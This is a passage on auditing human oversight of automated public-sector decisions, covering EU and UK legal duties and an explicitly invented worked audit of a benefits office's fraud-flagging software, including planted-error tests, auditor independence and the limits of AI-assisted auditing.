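The EU's AI Act comes closest to making overseers' powers a legal requirement. Article 14 sets requirements for providers, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

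These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in July, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
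| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems is broad because it depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the market, so later copies are exempt too if the design stays the same. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the Act's oversight duties would not apply to it, though other laws, such as data protection law, still would. An agency auditor can examine such a tool at any time, since the audit's criteria don't depend on these dates.

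The same regulation relaxed the duty to teach staff about AI. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller companies. A compliance auditor can therefore accept a suitable training programme without finding out whether anyone learned from it, while an agency auditor would still examine the caseworkers.

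Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A provider that follows a European standard referenced in the EU's *Official Journal* is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act, so the standard on human oversight will largely determine whether assessors use checklists or test real overseers.

The relevant European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 42105, an international document, gives guidance on human oversight. Langer and colleagues described both as still in development in 2025. Before relying on either, an auditor should check whether a final version exists and, for the European one, whether the *Official Journal* lists it.

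British law uses a less precise test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". People then have additional rights, including the right to contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The data protection regulator's guidance on AI, first published in 2020, partly explains what "meaningful" means. Reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. A compliance auditor who took this guidance seriously would need much of the evidence that an agency auditor collects, because a job description can't show whether reviewers actually weigh up the recommendations.

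The EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps such as Uber, goes further. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires platforms to:

- evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part;
- employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override those decisions;
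- protect these overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job;
- have a human decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account;
- give written reasons for such decisions, and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

The directive covers all three powers and both groups. Workers get reasons and a review, and overseers get the protection that Amber Lynch lacked when she asked for longer nursing-home stays. A platform that finds a high risk of discrimination must also take steps that may include changing the system or ending its use, which is a form of revision.

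A compliance auditor could check some of these duties from records, such as the dates of requests and replies, but records would not be enough for others. A platform could meet every deadline by sending the same two-sentence refusal, or name a human decision-maker for each closed account who only clicks "confirm", much like the symbolic reviews that the Amsterdam court rejected in Uber's case. To find out whether these decision-makers have real authority, the auditor would have to look for accounts they kept open against the software's recommendation and ask what happened afterwards.

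## A worked audit: combining the evidence into a finding

An auditor who uses several methods will often get results that seem to conflict, and still has to reach a verdict. The benefits office in this example, its staff and all its figures are invented.

The office's software scores each claim from 0 to 100 for suspected fraud and flags any that score 70 or more. A caseworker then confirms or rejects the flag. If she confirms it, the claimant's payments stop. The office's 20 caseworkers dealt with 24,000 flags last year. A fraud policy team of five officials sets the threshold, and an outside provider maintains the model.

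### The plan

The auditor names three groups and writes a criterion for each of their powers. The office, the caseworkers' union and a local advice centre comment on the draft. The auditor finalises the criteria before seeing any of the office's results, so that nobody can adjust a pass mark to fit the results.

| Group | Understanding | Refusal | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Notice at least 30 of 40 planted errors | Reject at least nine in ten of the errors they notice | Get a reasoned answer within 30 days to at least eight of ten fault reports |
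| Claimants | At least 24 of 30 can say which fact led to the flag and how to dispute it | Can have a person check the claim instead of the software, with at most one extra week's wait | Get payments back within 14 days of a justified appeal; the policy team learns why appeals succeed |
| Policy team | Knows roughly how many flags are wrong | Can stop the software safely within an hour | Can change the threshold within a week and get a fault in the model fixed within three months |

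Each planted error is a wrong flag on an invented claim. In 20 of the 40, the claimant received several months' back pay at once and the software treated it as one month's income. The other 20 involve various mistakes, such as confusing the claimant with someone of the same name. Caseworkers see only flagged claims, so the test can't show whether they would notice fraud that the software missed.

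The work takes about five months:

1. The office promises in writing not to discipline anyone over the results. It gives the auditor access to the log and blocks letters and payments for the invented claims. Staff learn that planted cases will appear within six months, but not when.
2. The auditor copies the policies, training records, contract and last year's full log, before anyone has a reason to tidy them.
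3. The auditor plants the 40 errors among about 4,000 real flags over two months, two for each caseworker. On those days and some others, the auditor asks caseworkers whether anything bothered them about a few of the day's cases.
4. The policy team carries out a stop drill.
5. The auditor interviews all 20 caseworkers and the policy team, and then tells them which cases were invented.
6. Thirty claimants, chosen at random, explain their letters in their own words. Another 40 volunteer for a test in which a coin toss decides who asks for a manual check. The audit's budget covers any late payments.
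7. The auditor traces 30 successful appeals and ten fault reports, all chosen at random.
8. Outside experts recheck 100 rejected flags and 200 confirmed ones, also chosen at random.

The tests come before the interviews because an hour of questions about wrong flags would make caseworkers look for them. This order also lets the auditor ask about particular cases in the interviews. The full debrief has to wait until the last error is in, since caseworkers who share an office would warn one another.

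### Results that seem to conflict

The policies are complete, and all 20 caseworkers have attended the training. They rejected 4% of flags last year. In interviews, 15 of the 20 say they feel free to disagree with the software. But nine, including six of those 15, describe a target that requires them to close every flag on the day it arrives. A caseworker who waits for an employer to return a call will miss it.

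In the planted-error test, caseworkers noticed errors in 22 flags but rejected only 12 of them. They caught 30% of the errors (95% confidence interval about 18% to 45%).

The auditor had given the same cases to three experienced investigators from another city, with an hour for each case, in case the office objected that the errors were unfairly hard. The investigators caught 36 of the 40 errors.

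The complete paperwork doesn't outweigh the test, because it shows only that the office gave caseworkers permission and a course. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, generally treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. It adds that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so more attendance sheets wouldn't help the office's case.

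The 4% override rate is inconclusive alone but useful alongside the experts' rechecks. The experts found that 75 of the 100 rejections they rechecked were justified, which suggests that caseworkers correctly rejected about 720 flags last year. If that was 30% of all wrong flags, there were 2,400 in total and caseworkers confirmed 1,680 of them. The experts also found 15 errors among the 200 confirmed flags they rechecked. Applying that error rate to all 23,040 confirmed flags gives about 1,730 errors.

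The two estimates rely on different samples and could easily have disagreed. Both are rough, with ranges of about 870 to 3,260 and 1,060 to 2,770. Even at the lowest figure, hundreds of people a year wrongly lose their payments.

The interviews are harder to reconcile with the test. The PCAOB's standard requires auditors to do whatever further work is needed to resolve inconsistent evidence, so the auditor goes back to the log. In March, the dashboard that tracks the same-day target broke for three weeks. Caseworkers rejected 7% of flags during those weeks, compared with 4% in February and April, and the experts judged about the usual share of the extra rejections to be justified. The target therefore probably suppresses justified rejections.

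The caseworkers who say they feel free to disagree may still be sincere, since nobody tells them off for rejecting a flag. But the delay from rejecting one counts against them under the target. The auditor gives the caseworkers' opinions less weight than their decisions, but keeps the nine accounts of the target because they explain a pattern that also appears in the log and the test.

### A verdict for each power and group

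| Group | Understanding | Refusal | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | **Not met.** Noticed 22 of 40 errors, including 17 of the 20 mixed errors but only 5 of the 20 involving back pay | **Not met.** Rejected 12 of the 22 they noticed | **Not met.** Two of ten fault reports got an answer in time |
| Claimants | **Not met.** 11 of 30 understood their letter | **Not met.** A manual check took three weeks longer | **Partly met.** 28 of 30 successful appellants got their payments back in time, but the policy team heard about none of the appeals |
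| Policy team | **Not met.** Tracked savings but not wrong flags | **Met.** Stopped the software in 40 minutes | **Partly met.** Changed the threshold in two days, but the provider takes nine months to fix the model |

The caseworkers' result for understanding needs to be broken down by type of error. They are good at spotting most wrong flags but usually miss those caused by back pay, because their screen shows monthly totals without the dates of the work.

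The claimants' result for revision also has two parts. Appeals work well for the people who bring them. Claimants won 660 of 1,100 last year, and the appeals unit restored their payments quickly. But in all 30 of the successful appeals the auditor traced, the unit closed the case without telling the policy team why the flag had been wrong. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the unit passes on the reason in fewer than one in ten successful appeals. As a result, the same mistake keeps happening to other people, and most of those affected don't appeal.

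Robodebt is a real precedent. Kyrou (2024) says in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech on the bill that created Australia's new review tribunal, that the old tribunal made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis of income averaging but didn't publish them. The department accepted the result in each case but kept using the method, and its Secretary never heard about the decisions. Government lawyers advised against challenging one decision because that would have put the method "squarely into the public arena".

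The auditor might write one of the findings like this:

> Caseworkers cannot reliably refuse wrong flags. They rejected 12 of the 22 planted errors they noticed, short of the criterion of nine in ten. They attributed seven of the other ten decisions to the same-day target and three to a rule that a team leader must countersign rejections but not confirmations. The log supports the first explanation, while the second rests on interviews and the written rule.

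An averaged score would hide this. Suppose the office used a scorecard with five measures: complete policies (100%), completed training (100%), staff who feel free to disagree (75%), appeals decided on time (92%) and planted errors caught (30%). The average is 79%, so the office would pass if the pass mark were 70%. It would still pass, with 73%, if caseworkers had caught none of the errors. Averaging across groups has the same fault, since the policy team's ability to stop the software doesn't help a claimant who can't understand her letter.

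A compliance checklist applied to the same file could produce a clean report:

| Checklist item | Evidence | Result | What the agency audit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers may reject flags | Written policy | Pass | They reject about half of the errors they notice |
| Caseworkers have had training | 20 of 20 attended | Pass | The slides have no example of back pay |
| A person decides on every flag | 59 of 59 sampled flags have a sign-off | Pass | About 7% of confirmed flags are wrong |
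| Claimants can appeal | Procedure and dates | Pass | The causes of successful appeals go no further |
| Someone can stop the software | Named official | Pass | The drill confirms it |

The compliance auditor would be right about all five items. The two audits agree on the last item, so an agency audit doesn't always give a worse result.

### Choices that no formula settles

The criteria required caseworkers to notice 30 of the 40 errors and reject nine in ten of those, which makes a pass mark of 27. The office had wanted 20, and the advice centre 36, the number that the experienced investigators caught. If there are 2,400 wrong flags a year, a pass mark of 20 would accept 1,200 wrongly stopped payments and one of 36 would accept 240. How many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable is a judgement that can't be calculated. In this audit the choice of pass mark made no difference, because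 caseworkers caught 12 errors, which is below all three. If they had caught 24, they would have passed under the office's mark and failed under the other two, so the auditor should publish the reasons for the pass mark.

The software's threshold involves a similar choice. Suppose that raising it from 70 to 80 would cut wrong flags from 2,400 to 900, but also cut correct flags from 21,600 to 14,100. The office would lose five correct flags for each honest claimant it spared. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much money the flags recover and what happens to a family that can't pay its rent. The policy team, which has a savings target, currently decides alone. An auditor shouldn't choose the threshold either, but can recommend that elected councillors do so in public, after hearing from claimants and seeing both sets of numbers.

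Sometimes nobody can oversee the task well. If the experienced investigators had caught only 14 of the 40 errors in an hour each, the audit should have found that reading the file can't protect claimants, however well caseworkers do it. Lowering the pass mark to 14 would have been a mistake.

Part of this office's work does have that problem. In eight of the 30 traced appeals, nothing in the file could have exposed the error. In one of these, a former partner had used the claimant's address, which only the claimant could have explained. The office could ask claimants for their side before it stops any payments, or drop the flags that caseworkers can't check. Gaube and colleagues make the related point that overseeing systems of many interacting AI agents in real time may be infeasible, so these systems may need built-in limits before anyone deploys them.

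### Who should carry out the audit

The policy team shouldn't audit its own threshold, and the provider shouldn't audit its own model. An outside firm is better, but if the office chooses and pays the firm, the firm has a reason to keep its client happy.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their auditors, and often paid less for an audit than taking the measurements would have cost. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it.

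For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A technical agency repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants were more truthful about those in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

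A national audit body could do the same for benefits offices by assigning the auditor, paying a fixed fee and having a second auditor repeat a fifth of the rechecks. Interviews are harder to repeat than pollution readings, because people remember what they said the first time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of leading AI companies, recommends further safeguards, including public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services. Current practice is often weaker. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered didn't specify who the auditor was. Most of the people involved in the audits were neither external nor independent, although about two-thirds of these audits were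 only concepts or proposals.

Independent auditors can still be misled by evidence that someone has altered. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three things: who controls and pays the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system, and who could have changed the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the audit's overall grade. They designed the scheme for audits that involve AI agents, and they think a conventional audit is enough for software that only scores applications. Two of their questions are still useful here.

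An outside firm paid by the office would get a 2 for control. The log is on the provider's server, where the provider could edit it, so the evidence would get a 1. Paying the firm from a central fund would raise the control grade to 3 but leave the overall grade at 1. The office would do better to send a copy of the log every night to a body that neither it nor the provider controls. The auditor can also easily check the log against the 40 planted cases, since the auditor knows what happened in each.

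### How far AI can help the auditor

AI tools can search 24,000 log entries for identical reasons or suggest errors to plant, but auditors who use these tools can develop the automation bias they are testing for.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without. The average share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with assistance. But the students judged what counted as a failure, and with assistance they saw the AI's verdict first. When the AI reported a failure, they recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

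The chatbot and the AI assistants all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared blind spots. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to estimate how many independent opinions a group provides:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

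An Australian review of an automated system for penalising welfare recipients shows what can happen when nobody checks an AI's work. The government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about $290,000 to write the report. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, it cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law, noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and disclosed its use of AI in a corrected version, but said the corrections didn't affect the findings. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

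In the benefits audit, AI can therefore search, transcribe and suggest, while people judge the evidence. The auditor should write down a verdict before reading any AI draft and open every source the report cites. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require that a named person sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it. A colleague could plant a few mistakes in the AI's summaries to test whether the signer reads them.

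### Remedies and the retest

Gaube and colleagues list conditions for successful oversight, from having the right information to being able to act on it in time. The list helps auditors match remedies to the causes of failures in oversight.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Time: the same-day target penalises waiting for an answer | Stop the clock while a caseworker waits for a claimant or employer |
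| Authority: only rejections need a countersignature | Let caseworkers reject flags alone, and have team leaders check a random sample of all decisions |
| Interface: the screen hides when the claimant earned the money | Show the dates next to the total, and add back-pay cases to the training |
| Information: appeals and fault reports go nowhere | Send the reasons to the policy team each month, and require a written answer |
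| Contract: the provider takes nine months to fix the model | Require fixes within three months, with a right to end the contract |
| No effective safeguard yet: caseworkers miss most back-pay errors | Withdraw back-pay flags until the screen works |

The test results show why the office needs more than one remedy. If it fixes only the screen, and caseworkers become as good at spotting back pay as other errors, they will notice 34 of 40 errors but, at their current rate, reject only about 19. If it fixes only the target and the countersignature, they can reject at most the 22 they already notice. They could pass the mark of 27 only if the office fixes all three.

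Claimants need remedies too. The office should rewrite its letters with their help and add staff for manual checks. It also owes money to people it has already harmed. Suppose 2,600 of last year's confirmed flags involved a lump-sum payment. At 24 minutes each, two caseworkers could recheck them all in about 14 weeks.

The auditor reports on 30 June 2027 and gives the office until 30 September to make the changes. The retest will start on an unannounced day between January and March 2028, after staff have had time to get used to the new screen. It will use 80 new errors, because a result of exactly 27 out of 40 would leave a range of 52% to 80%, while 54 out of 80 would narrow it to 57% to 77%. Under the report's terms, if the office fails again, it must stop suspending payments on the basis of the software's flags, and a named director is responsible for doing this.

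### How the office might game the next audit

Caseworkers might learn to recognise the invented claims, for example because those claims have no history of letters or phone calls. The auditor can reduce this risk by building them from old claims with the details changed, and can check the log for signs of it. If caseworkers spend 25 minutes on invented claims and 6 minutes on similar real ones, they have probably spotted the test.

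Managers might relax the target from January to March or put their best caseworkers on flags during those months. The auditor should therefore compare staffing, review times and rejection rates in that period with those in the months before and after.

The numbers can also improve without any benefit to claimants. Caseworkers could reject more flags at random, which the experts' rechecks would expose. The appeals unit could send a monthly email that nobody on the policy team reads, so the auditor should look for a decision that cites an appeal. The office could settle strong cases informally before they count as appeals. To detect this, the auditor can take a random sample of people whose payments stopped and find out what happened to each.

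If the same audit covers many offices, the auditor can check the combined results for clustering. In Gujarat, false pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. If suspiciously many benefits offices catch 54 or 55 of the 80 errors and hardly any catch 52 or 53, a different auditor should repeat the tests.
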